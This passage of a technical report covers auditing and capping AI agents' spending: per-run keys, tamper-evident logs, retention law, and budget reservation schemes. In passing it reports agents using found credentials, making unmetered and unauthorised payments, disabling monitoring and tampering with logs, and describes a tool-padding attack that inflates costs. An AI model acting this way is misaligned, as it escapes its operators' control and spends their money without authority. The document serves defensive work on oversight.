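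Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can connect to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because every formal check passes. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can attribute each call to the account the agent runs under, but that account does not identify the human.

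Giving each run its own identity fixes this. When the engineer starts a run, an authorisation service creates a new key and stores it with the run, the engineer's name and the grant. The harness receives only this key. For each request, the gateway looks up the key, records the run in the log, and then contacts the provider with the provider's key, which the agent never holds. The provider may still send one bill for 900 dollars, but the gateway's log shows how much of it came from each of the three runs. When a run ends, the service cancels its key, so any later attempt to use it is suspicious.

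The log has to identify an agent by its key. OpenTelemetry's field for the agent's name contains whatever text the application supplies, so a misconfigured script could record its spending under another agent's name. With a separate key for each agent, the log shows which key a request was charged to, but not whether the agent or a thief sent it. Separate keys also can't be used to attribute spending through other credentials, such as those the agent found in the RSIGym case.

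Agents can complicate the accounts further by starting other agents. Suppose the main coding agent spends 180 dollars itself and starts two sub-agents, one to clean the training data for 90 dollars and one to grade stories for 60. The data cleaner starts its own checker, which spends 45. The run has cost 375 dollars, including 135 for the data-cleaning branch. To calculate these totals, the auditor needs the log to record a separate identity for each sub-agent and the name of its parent. If the checker's record lacks a parent, the auditor can't assign its 45 dollars to a task. If the data cleaner lends the checker its key, the log will show one agent spending 135 dollars, and the auditor won't be able to tell which of the two was wasteful.

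The authorisation service can record which agent created which as it issues keys. To create a sub-agent, an agent requests another key from the service, which stores the new key with the parent's identity and the original grant. Copying the original grant matters because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, agents in the middle of a chain may drop or summarise the task they received. For example, "Use the commercial model for grading only" could reach the checker as "use the commercial model".

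The chain is harder to preserve when the money goes to an outside company. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a sub-agent charges 847 dollars to the user's card, within a limit of 1,500 dollars. The user should be able to trace the charge back through both agents to the original request. But the credential the sub-agent presents to the payment service does not contain the chain, and the review found no standard mechanism for including it. Until one exists, the operator has to keep the tree itself and store the payment's reference number with it.

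### Reducing the log without losing the evidence

Complete logs are expensive to store and search, and they end up containing secrets. The 40 stories from Wednesday's call would take up about 240 kilobytes at four characters per token, while the record's other fields need perhaps one kilobyte. Operators usually cut costs by sampling, summarising or removing content.

Sampling means keeping only a share of the records, such as one in ten. It works well for estimating averages, such as how long a typical request takes, but badly for checking budgets and permissions. A budget check needs the sum of all charges, and an estimate from a tenth of them cannot show whether a run stopped at 495 dollars or 505. A breach of the grant may consist of very few calls. A logger that kept each request with a probability of one in ten would have missed all 15 unmetered requests in the RSIGym run about 21 per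 cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 15). It would miss a single unauthorised payment 90 per cent of the time.

The operator cannot solve this by setting the sampler to keep expensive calls, because many samplers decide what to keep when an operation begins, and the cost of a model call depends on a reply that does not exist yet. OpenTelemetry's rules for agent calls list the fields that should be available for that early decision: the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These fields do not include the price or the grant, but a sampler could use the address to keep every request to an unfamiliar server, which would help with detecting unauthorised channels.

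The operator should keep every record of cost and permission, not just a sample. These records also take up the least space. At one kilobyte per record, a run with 10,000 calls would produce about ten megabytes. The operator can save far more space by sampling long texts, timing measurements and routine program output.

A summary is safer than no record only if it keeps the details the three tests depend on. Surapani and colleagues suggest full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. It is hard to decide in advance which actions are high-risk, though, because Wednesday's request cost only 1.52 dollars. AgentTrace's wrappers store summaries of a function's inputs and results, but a summary such as "one text in, one text out" could describe either grading or writing.

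Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in a test on harmful actions in general, not resource misuse. Their method uses simple rules to choose which actions a language model should examine. It missed two unsafe runs because the logs recorded browser clicks by the element's number on the page rather than the button's text, so the rules could not distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. The equivalent for spending would be a log that records a purchase only as "item 14".

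One approach is to give the examining model the full text of everything the agent wrote, including commands, messages and reasoning, but to shorten ordinary tool output such as web pages. This works well for most resource misuse, where the agent's own commands are the main evidence. It is riskier for prompt injection, because the hostile instruction may be in the part of a web page that was cut. Storing the original output and shortening only the model's copy preserves that evidence.

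Storing the original also creates a risk, because it may contain passwords and personal data. Greptime describes three options in the OpenTelemetry conventions: record no content, put it in the span, or keep it in separate storage and put only a reference in the span. If the content is in the span, anyone who can read the trace can read it. Separate storage allows stricter access rules and a different retention period for the text, and the conventions recommend it for sensitive data or large volumes. The Wednesday record handles the stories this way. The arguments could go in separate storage too, provided the auditor has access.

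Removing secrets can also destroy evidence. AgentTrace's contextual surface includes the headers of web requests, which often carry the key the request is billed to. If the logger replaces every key with asterisks, a request on a colleague's key looks the same as one on the grading key, and the auditor can no longer tell which key was used. The logger should instead replace each key with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the key that nobody can turn back into it. The auditor can then compare that fingerprint with those of the keys in the grant without handling the keys themselves.

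## Can the log be trusted, and how long should it be kept?

The fingerprints that replace keys in a log come from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Operators can use the same calculation to detect changes to the log itself. But an unchanged log can still mislead an auditor, because integrity is only one of three properties a log needs.

Suppose an auditor opens Wednesday's record of the 40 stories three weeks later. The record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed it since the gateway wrote it. The log is complete if it has an entry for every request the agent made. An entry is truthful if it describes what happened, which here means that the agent did request 40 stories and the price was $1.52.

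Each property can fail without the others. The ledger in the RSIGym experiment was intact and accurate, but it was missing 15 requests. A harness log can be intact and complete, yet contain reasoning that the agent wrote to mislead its readers. Cryptography mainly protects integrity. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) accept that a malicious program could put garbage into their log. Their method ensures only that nobody can later hide or change a correctly inserted entry without leaving evidence.

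Log integrity is a practical concern with agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of recent incidents in which some agents disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

### A store that accepts only new entries

The simplest protection is a separate store of the kind Zhang and colleagues use, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The gateway sends each entry there as soon as it has written it, and the agent has no credential for the store. If the agent takes over the gateway, it can write false entries from then on, but it cannot change the entries already stored.

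Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses the harder case of a machine that has to keep its own log for a while. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, notes that a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine would remove the problem. Without one, the operator has to decide how often to send entries, based on how often an attacker might take over the machine, because entries not yet sent are at risk.

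Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey recommend a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The administrator of an append-only store may still be able to change its settings or replace its files. If that administrator is also the engineer whose agent overspent, an outside auditor needs a way to check the log without trusting the engineer.

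### A chain of three entries

A hash function always gives the same code for the same text, and a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry is calculated from that entry and the code before it. Here are three entries from Wednesday, with invented codes shortened to four characters:

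| Entry | Content | Input to the hash function | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, grade 3 stories, 0.05 dollars | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, write 40 stories, 1.52 dollars | 7c1e and entry 2 | b04a |
| 3 | 14:09, rent the GPU for an hour, 3.00 dollars | b04a and entry 3 | e93d |

Suppose someone changes "write" to "grade" in entry 2. The entry now gives a different code, say 51f7, which does not match the b04a in the log. The forger can replace b04a with 51f7, but then entry 3 no longer matches its own code, which was calculated partly from b04a. If the forger recalculates that code too, every entry matches again, and the chain ends in 2ad8 instead of e93d. The change can then be detected only if someone else has kept a copy of e93d.

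Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key that changes with every entry. The machine uses key A1 to seal the code of entry 1, then calculates A2 = hash(A1), erases A1 and uses A2 for the next entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only A4. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover A2 and reseal an altered entry 2. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps A1, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every seal.

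The intruder could still cut off the end of the chain, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. The method therefore finishes each log with a closing entry. To close the log after entry 2, the intruder would need A3, which the machine has already erased. The trusted machine would detect that the log had no valid ending.

Nothing protects the entries written after the takeover. From that point, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants.

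### A tree whose root someone else holds

Chains are slow to check, because an auditor who holds only the latest code needs every entry back to the one in question. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that the log contained one randomly chosen event. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes because it used a Merkle tree, a structure already well known for protecting data that does not change.

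transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records. The logger first hashes each record separately. It then hashes the first two codes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single code, the root. A change to any record changes the root.

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the logger supplies the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with the hash of record 1, combines that with the hash of records 3 and 4, and compares the outcome with the root. The proof for a four-record log therefore contains two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For about a million records (2^20), the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach's proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes because they also include the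 path to the newest record.

The operator then deposits the root with another party, such as an accounting firm. If the operator sends the root every hour, the firm stores 32 bytes an hour and does not see the stories. Anyone who changes Wednesday's entry on Thursday will produce a root that differs from the firm's copy. But the firm's copy would not reveal a change made to a new entry before the next deposit, because the deposited root would already include that change.

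A dishonest operator could also rewrite the log and deposit a new root to hide the change. Crosby and Wallach therefore require the logger to prove that each later tree contains everything in the earlier one, in the same order. Someone has to check these proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers.

The extra computing is modest. On one processor core in 2009, the prototype handled 1,750 events per second, so it could have logged a run of 10,000 calls in about six seconds. But the tree doesn't include calls that nobody logged, and finding those calls requires comparing the log with someone else's records.

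### The agent ledger in Airlock

Airlock applies these methods to agents that may take control of their own machine. The agent runs in one virtual machine and its supervisor runs in another on the same computer. The processor isolates the two from each other and from the computer's main operating system. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so each network or disk request goes through the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the user's policy and logs it. An agent with full control of its own machine would still have no access to the log.

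This log, called the agent ledger, contains four kinds of record:

- Policy records identify each set of network or file rules that the supervisor loads, so an auditor can tell which rules applied to a decision.
- File records give each request to the file system and whether the supervisor allowed it.
- Connection records give the destination of each new connection the agent opens.
- Egress records cover the connections and address lookups that leave the supervisor's machine, so the ledger shows what went out as well as what the agent asked for.

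The ledger summarises some file requests because they are so frequent: the agent made 236,000 in one benchmark run. The ledger keeps a separate record of every file the agent creates, renames or deletes, but combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record. It does not record inbound traffic.

The ledger chains its records and, every two seconds by default, calculates a Merkle root for the new ones. It sends the root, along with as many of the records as fit in 8 kilobytes, to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service outside the device. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until its record is in Azure Confidential Ledger, because a connection can't be undone once it has left the device, but file requests do not wait. The ledger writes a record every ten seconds even when there is no activity, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a broken logger.

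If an intruder later takes over the supervisor's machine too, the deposited records survive. Of the records made before the takeover, the intruder can alter only the last few seconds of file requests, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Anything added to the ledger after the takeover is unreliable, as in Schneier and Kelsey's method.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the delay on 12 tasks, running each six times. The ledger delayed each new HTTPS connection by an average of 259 milliseconds. Tasks opened an average of 14.6 connections, which added 3.8 seconds, while logging file requests added 0.07 seconds. Overall, the ledger increased the average time per task from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or 4 per cent. Without Airlock, the same tasks took 85.7 seconds, so the whole design added about 11 per cent. No processor with the required features was on sale, so the team imitated those features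 on a small development board and describes the results as an approximation. The tests measured speed and included no attempted break-ins, so the case for security rests on the design.

That argument assumes that the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's software work correctly, that the user has chosen the right policies, and that the outside ledger is append-only. The guarantees exclude physical attacks and the misuse of authorised remote services. The second exclusion matters for resource misuse because an agent that uses the grading key to write stories is misusing an authorised service. The ledger would record only a permitted connection to the commercial model, not the tokens used, the prices or a full trace of the agent's computations. It is therefore good evidence of which services the agent connected to, but weak evidence of how much it used them or why. Even in the record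 of connections, the 15 unmetered requests in RSIGym could look ordinary if they went to the same address as the agent's own model.

### Thirty days, six months or a year

A trustworthy log is no use if the operator deletes it before anyone checks it. The table applies three retention periods to the test-currency case, which OpenAI discovered on 25 September 2026, 91 days after the payment.

| Retention period | Deletion of the June record | Situation at discovery | Oldest run still available |
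|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26 July 2026 | Deleted 61 days earlier | 26 August 2026 |
| Six months | 26 December 2026 | 92 days left | 25 March 2026 |
| One year | 26 June 2027 | 274 days left | 25 September 2025 |

With a 30-day limit, the review in September would have found nothing. Six months would have been enough for this case if OpenAI suspended deletion when it opened the investigation. The last column matters because an investigator who finds one such payment will want to know whether earlier models did the same. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 72 days after the first attempt to misuse its package server.

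One case cannot establish how long discovery usually takes. An operator's own experience may not help either, because an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days will rarely find an older case. Nearly all the cases it knows about will have been discovered within a month, so the 30-day limit will look sufficient.

Storage is a weak reason to delete cost records early, since a thousand runs of 10,000 calls each would take up only about ten gigabytes.

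### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide them to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

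None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the change took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

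An agent that improves a story-writing model almost certainly falls into neither group, so these articles would not help its operator choose a retention period. For a system that does fall under the Act, six months would cover a 91-day delay. But Article 12 is about tracing how a system functions, and a log could allow that without containing a budget or a price.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a broader standard in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. One of the report's ten principles for managing agents is auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Under this principle, the agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The organisation deploying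 the agent should protect the log against tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

The principle is not binding and sets no retention period. Its list of what to log also leaves out prices and budgets, as the common log formats do. The report does cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger that lets users check what an agent did for them without having to approve each step.

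The report also covers agent identity, which affects whether a log entry correctly records who acted. It cites the OpenID Foundation's advice that an agent should identify itself as acting on a user's behalf rather than pose as the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so the service that receives one can verify that the agent sent it. If the service keeps the signed request, an auditor has evidence of the sender from outside the operator's log.

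In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still gathering evidence on agents. Bengio and colleagues describe a request for information on agent security from NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, and planned NIST reports on security controls for AI systems. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk already calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy a system. Neither the request nor the planned reports oblige anyone to log an agent's actions or to keep the log for a set time.

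### Personal data and employees' work

The main objection to keeping full traces is privacy. If an employee asks an agent to sort a mailbox, the trace may contain customers' addresses, a colleague's sick note and the employee's unfinished drafts. A good record also names the person who delegated the task, so a manager checking the log for a 12-dollar charge could learn how often that employee asked for help and at what hours. The longer traces are kept, the more data a thief could steal. Google's guidance on secure agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, treats logs as targets for attack that need their own protection. The AI Act allows for the privacy objection, since other laws, particularly those on personal data, can override its six-month minimum retention period.

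Deleting the whole log quickly would hurt some of the people that deletion is meant to protect. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person who delegates a task should be able to contest the result afterwards. An employee accused of ordering an expensive job would need the log as evidence that the agent started it without being asked.

One answer is field-level encryption, in which the operator encrypts the price, the run identifier and the text of a request with different keys, so an auditor can receive the first two keys without the third. Schneier and Kelsey's design does something similar for whole entries, deriving each entry's key partly from the type of entry. The trusted machine then gives a reviewer only the keys for the types that reviewer may read. The design also calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text, so a reviewer who can't read an entry can still confirm that nobody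 has altered it. Some person or department still has to hold all the keys, and employees have to trust them.

A company can also separate access to cost from access to content. The finance department would see what each run cost and which grant it used, and only an investigator with a stated reason could open the text. This would protect employees' text from casual reading, but investigators who open it only when the cost looks wrong would miss some misuse, such as Wednesday's request for 40 stories. The company should therefore also have investigators read a few runs chosen at random, and tell employees that it does so.

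The third answer is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The operator could keep cost and permission records for a year and delete the text sooner. Thirty days would be too short for the text, though, because cost records alone would not have revealed the test-currency case. For an agent that can make payments or search for credentials, a reasonable compromise would be to keep its commands and messages for six months, and the web pages and documents it read for less time.

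An operator can delete text without breaking the protection of the remaining log if the chain contains only the hash of the encrypted text and that hash stays in place. Crosby and Wallach's design also lets the logger prove that it deleted only what the rules allowed. Entries that must be kept carry a mark, and the logger copies the mark to every branch of the tree above them. An auditor can then confirm that each deleted branch had no mark, without seeing its contents.

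Data is harder to delete from Airlock's ledger, because the ledger deposits records as well as roots in a service that never removes anything. This preserves evidence if someone wipes the device, but even a file name can reveal an illness or a dismissal. An operator with a duty to delete personal data could deposit only the roots and give up the outside copy of the records. Or it could encrypt the records before depositing them and destroy the key when the retention period ends.

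## How do budget controls work, and when do they fail?

A budget control can prevent spending that a log would only record, but some controls that operators call "limits" take effect only after the money has been spent.

### Four controls on the same call

Suppose the coding agent has spent 499.50 of its 500 dollars and requests a model call that could cost up to 3 dollars and will in fact cost 2. The outcome depends on which control the operator has installed:

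| Control | How it works | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sends the engineer a message when spending passes a threshold, such as 400 dollars | The call goes ahead, and so does every later call until somebody acts |
| Check after the call | Adds up the actual cost once the reply arrives, then blocks further calls if the total is over the cap | The total reaches 501.50 dollars, then spending stops |
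| Check before the call | Compares the most the call could cost with the remaining balance | The gateway refuses the call, but two calls checked at the same moment could both pass on the strength of the same money |
| Reservation with settlement | Sets aside the most the call could cost, then replaces that sum with the actual cost | The gateway refuses the call, and no two calls can ever rely on the same money |

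An alert limits losses only if someone responds to it quickly. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has described an agent that made over 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. At that rate, more than $800 a minute, the agent would have spent over $12,000 if an engineer had taken 15 minutes to respond to an alert.

Checking spending after each call limits the overshoot to roughly one call, provided that the calls come one at a time. Khan tested five existing controls with a cap of 2 cents on a task in which an agent keeps retrying. All five overshot the cap in all 30 runs. Two of them, a cost-counting add-on and the LiteLLM gateway, tracked spending but checked it only after each reply. The other three, built into the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns. Step limits control spending poorly because the cost of a step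 varies so much. In a related test with a lower cap and a wordier model, they let spending reach 1,395 per cent of the cap.

Khan's own program, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the budget in the same 30 runs. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Another 160 runs at different levels of randomness provide better evidence, with no overspending and no wrongly refused calls. The technique doesn't need elaborate software, since a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimate did just as well for a single agent.

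### Reservation and settlement, step by step

Wednesday's request for 40 stories shows how a reservation works. The agent had $312.40 left, and the call eventually cost $1.52. Suppose the gateway allows replies of up to 80,000 tokens.

1. The gateway calculates the most the call could cost. The 4,000 input tokens cost 0.02 dollars and the longest permitted reply would cost 2.00, which makes 2.02.
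2. In a single step that no other request can interrupt, the gateway compares 2.02 with the available balance and subtracts it. The balance falls to 310.38 dollars. If the money had not been there, the gateway would have refused the call.
3. The gateway writes the reservation and the intended call to permanent storage, so that both survive a crash.
4. It sends the request to the provider, with the limit of 80,000 tokens attached.
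5. When the reply arrives with a count of the tokens used, the gateway charges 1.52 dollars and returns the other 0.50. The balance is now 310.88 dollars.
6. If the gateway can establish that the request never left, it returns the whole 2.02 dollars.

The difficult case is a crash between steps 4 and 5. The provider may have written the stories and charged for them, or it may never have received the request, and the gateway has no reply to show which happened. *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation unless a better measurement is available. It never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that the call did not happen. When the system restarts, it may ask the provider for a receipt if the operator has installed a routine for this, but it does not resend the call.

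This rule can take 2.02 dollars from the agent's budget for a call that may have cost nothing. It would be worse if the gateway returned the money after every lost reply, because an agent on a bad connection could then keep making the same 1.52-dollar call while its balance stayed at 312.40. *Bounded Autonomy* also prevents the agent from spending the money, but leaves the reservation pending until somebody has established the outcome.

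*Agent libOS* shows how to order these steps, but it is not a finished accounting system. It counts tokens and calls, not prices, and it counts a call once even if the software contacted the provider several times to complete it. An operator who wants a cap in dollars still has to add the provider's prices and check the totals against the bill.

### Three sub-agents and one balance

Step 2 has to be uninterruptible because agents often work in parallel. Suppose a run has a cap of $10.00 and has spent $9.40. Three sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, and each sees $0.60 left and makes a call costing $0.50. The run ends at $10.90, even though every sub-agent checked the balance before spending.

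If sub-agents must reserve money before spending it, the first to reach the ledger reserves 0.50 dollars, leaving 0.10 dollars available. The other two also request 0.50 dollars each and are refused, so the run ends at 9.90 dollars. With the plain check, the overspend grows with the number of sub-agents, and ten in the same position would have taken the total to 14.40 dollars.

Programmers call this a race. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents that made real calls to a small commercial model, each costing 0.023 cents. The program estimated each call at 0.031 cents. Khan ran each design 30 times:

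| Budget design | Cap (cents) | Calls admitted | Spent (cents) | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 0.060 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.023 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three, in Rust | 0.060 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split into three, in Rust | 0.100 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.001 | 0 of 30 |

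The last design spent so little because Khan tested it with a much shorter prompt. A lock makes other sub-agents wait while one of them reads and changes the balance. The near-identical runs show how the race works but don't measure how often it happens in practice. A lower cap or a more expensive call triggers the race, and the unlocked counter was safe whenever the cap covered all three calls.

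The locked counter works only if every programmer remembers to use the lock. Khan's alternative relies on a rule in the programming language Rust that a value can have only one owner at a time. When the main agent splits its budget among three sub-agents, it gives up the original. If a programmer writes code that copies a budget or spends it twice, the Rust compiler rejects the program before it can run. This makes both mistakes impossible within one program but, as Khan acknowledges, does not make the cap itself any tighter.

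The remedy is also narrow, because none of the frameworks in Khan's survey is written in Rust and the protection covers only a single running program. Copies of an agent on separate machines need a shared ledger that they all check over the network. Khan sketches such a service but has not evaluated one.

Splitting a budget among sub-agents can also leave money unused. At the lower cap, each of the three sub-agents received 0.020 cents, which was too little for a call estimated at 0.031 cents, so none of them could spend its share. One shared balance with a lock would have paid for at least one call.

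### What the catalogue of 63 overruns can support

Eleven entries in Khan's catalogue of overspending involve delegation to several agents at once, so the race is not only a laboratory problem. But the way Khan compiled the catalogue limits what we can conclude from it.

Khan selected agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. Each project also had to offer some limit on cost or tokens, or have a bug report with overspending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' public bug reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", examined 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 describe a confirmed overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers admit that a budget feature is missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a feature, and 5 are borderline.

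A second person independently labelled each report, for example as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug or a feature request. The two labellers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This check did not cover the figure of 63, because that comes from Khan's coarser grouping of the same reports.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many independent projects, but it was built by searching for failures, so it cannot give a failure rate. It also excludes closed products. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 agent projects chosen by popularity alone and found candidate reports in 12 of them. One person did all the labelling for this second group, often from a title and first comment. The check suggests that the original selection was not wildly unusual, but it does not give a failure rate either.

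The recorded losses are also smaller than the warnings about thousands of dollars might suggest. The largest in the catalogue is about 2,150 dollars, which accounts for most of the recorded total. A user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost 235 dollars in four days. The catalogue could easily miss the worst cases, because people with large bills may complain to the provider instead of posting on a public bug tracker.

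Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 entries, and misreported or invisible costs for 22. In 12, the software had no working overall cap, and in 6 it silently ignored a user's setting. These counts are a rough guide, because the second labeller often disagreed about causes (kappa was only 0.44). The ignored settings still deserve attention, because an operator who has set a limit will reasonably believe it is working. Operators can test a limit by setting a cap of a few cents and checking whether the agent stops.

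### The cost of reserving too much

A reservation keeps spending under the cap only if the estimate is high enough, but a high estimate can reserve money that the request never uses. By default, Khan's program estimates the input size from the length of the text, applies a safety margin, and assumes the longest permitted reply.

Khan's figures for the excess are inconsistent. The abstract says that this method reserves four to six times the actual cost. The body of the paper gives a mean of 6.20 times and a median of 2.51 over 5,190 calls, but a later passage describes 6.2 as the median. If the first pair is right, a typical call reserves two and a half times what it needs, and a minority reserve so much more that they raise the mean far above that. The few calls with enormous estimates would then be a bigger concern for an operator than the typical call, because they can block everything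 else while they run.

Khan gives the example of a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50 each. It would spend $500 a day and reserve $3,000. If the provider bills at the end of the month, those reservations are only entries in the company's own ledger. If the company pays in advance, it has to keep the extra money in its account.

Reserving too much for each task can also make a program refuse work that the budget could have covered. In one live test, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents, leaving nearly a fifth of the budget unused. Some refusals were unavoidable, since all 40 tasks would have cost about 7.3 cents.

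Better estimates reduce the waste. An estimator that learns from earlier calls brought the median down to 2.11 times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input tokens brought it to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call, or about 2.5 to 5 hours over 10,000 calls. The coding agent might accept that delay on its few expensive calls and use the rough estimate for the thousands of cheap ones.

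### Charges that the estimate cannot bound

Some models produce reasoning that the provider bills for but does not return with the answer. According to Khan, this hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and the limit on the reply's length does not cover it. Suppose the gateway reserves $0.025 for 1,000 output tokens, at $25 per million. If the model also produces 20,000 hidden tokens, the output alone costs more than $0.50, and the run may end above its cap even though the gateway worked correctly.

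Khan advises operators to use the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control, and to also reserve enough money to cover that limit. This works, but it ties up more money than the calls use, because nobody can predict how much of the limit a model will use. Reservations on such calls were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

Settlement can also fail because the gateway usually takes the actual cost from the provider's report, which is sometimes wrong or incomplete. If a user cancels a reply halfway, for example, the final token count may never arrive. Khan simulated the effect with a cap of 2 cents and 1,000 sessions for each level of error. With accurate reports, no session exceeded the cap. When the reports showed half the true usage, 666 sessions overshot, by an average of 13.9 per cent of the cap. When they showed a fifth, every session overshot, and average spending was well over twice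 the cap.

The ledger did not show this because it contained only the reported charges. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every third call reduced the number of overshoots at the worst of these levels from 1,000 to 593, and the average excess from 138 to 22.9 per cent. Few providers keep their bills current to within three calls, so a real operator would probably get worse results.

### Old tool results that cost money again and again

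A run can also become expensive even when each request stays within its limits, as OWASP notes about unbounded consumption. This often happens because the model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation so far, including old tool results, with each new request. The provider charges for all of it every time.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses, such as a remote debugging service. The tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text, along with a suggestion to run another check. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's keys, because the victim's own agent makes the expensive calls.

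If the first prompt has *P* tokens, every tool result has *T* tokens and the agent makes *N* model calls, the total input is

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*.

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 10,000, a run of 20 calls uses 1.94 million input tokens. At the earlier price of 5 dollars per million, that is 9.70 dollars. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the total to 7.88 million tokens and 39.40 dollars, about four times as much. (Many providers charge less for text they have processed recently, which softens the effect.)

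Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six model families. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call's input. Even so, the most expensive session cost only $3.40 at list prices. The most expensive harmless session cost $0.025, though, and the difference would matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a day.

Deleting old results is an unsatisfactory remedy because the agent may need them. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded only twice when the harness deleted the history. When it compressed the history by fixed rules, they succeeded 10 times with one provider's model and 11 times with another's. Keeping the full text raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 per cent.

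The defence in *Persistent Billable State* combines this compression with four limits, which the harness checks before it puts a tool's result into the next request:

- The size cap restricts how large the whole prompt may become.
- The growth monitor looks at how much the prompt has grown since the previous call.
- The recursion limit restricts how many further rounds of tool calls a result can set off.
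- The spending cap restricts the total cost of the session.

Each limit can catch attacks that another misses. A growth monitor is well placed to catch an attacker who begins with small, harmless results and enlarges them once the session looks established. A more patient attacker can keep every increase just below the monitor's threshold, or spread the padding over several tools so that none looks unusual. The recursion limit and the spending cap still apply, because they track totals for the whole session.

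When Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recurring attacks, the four limits contained all of them under each of three settings. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because a live attacker can probe the limits and adapt.

With a fixed spending cap of $0.10, an agent completed 13 of 24 legitimate workflows. When the cap allowed further spending as long as the workflow was making progress, the agent completed 22, and the control interrupted none of them before they had finished. This was a small test on one model. A progress-based cap also requires someone to define progress in a way that neither an attacker nor a stuck agent can imitate.

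Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of Model Context Protocol (MCP) software and found signs of at least one of these four safeguards in only 71. None had all four. The search could not detect limits that operators set elsewhere, such as in a gateway.

### Budgets that retries cannot renew

*Bounded Autonomy* uses a trusted controller, called the Host, to verify the agent's progress. The Host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before the run begins, and it does not accept the word of the agent or a tool that a subtask is finished. For example, an airline's agent might have to find a booking, change it and refund the difference. The Host releases the budget for the refund only after checking in the airline's own database that the booking has changed.

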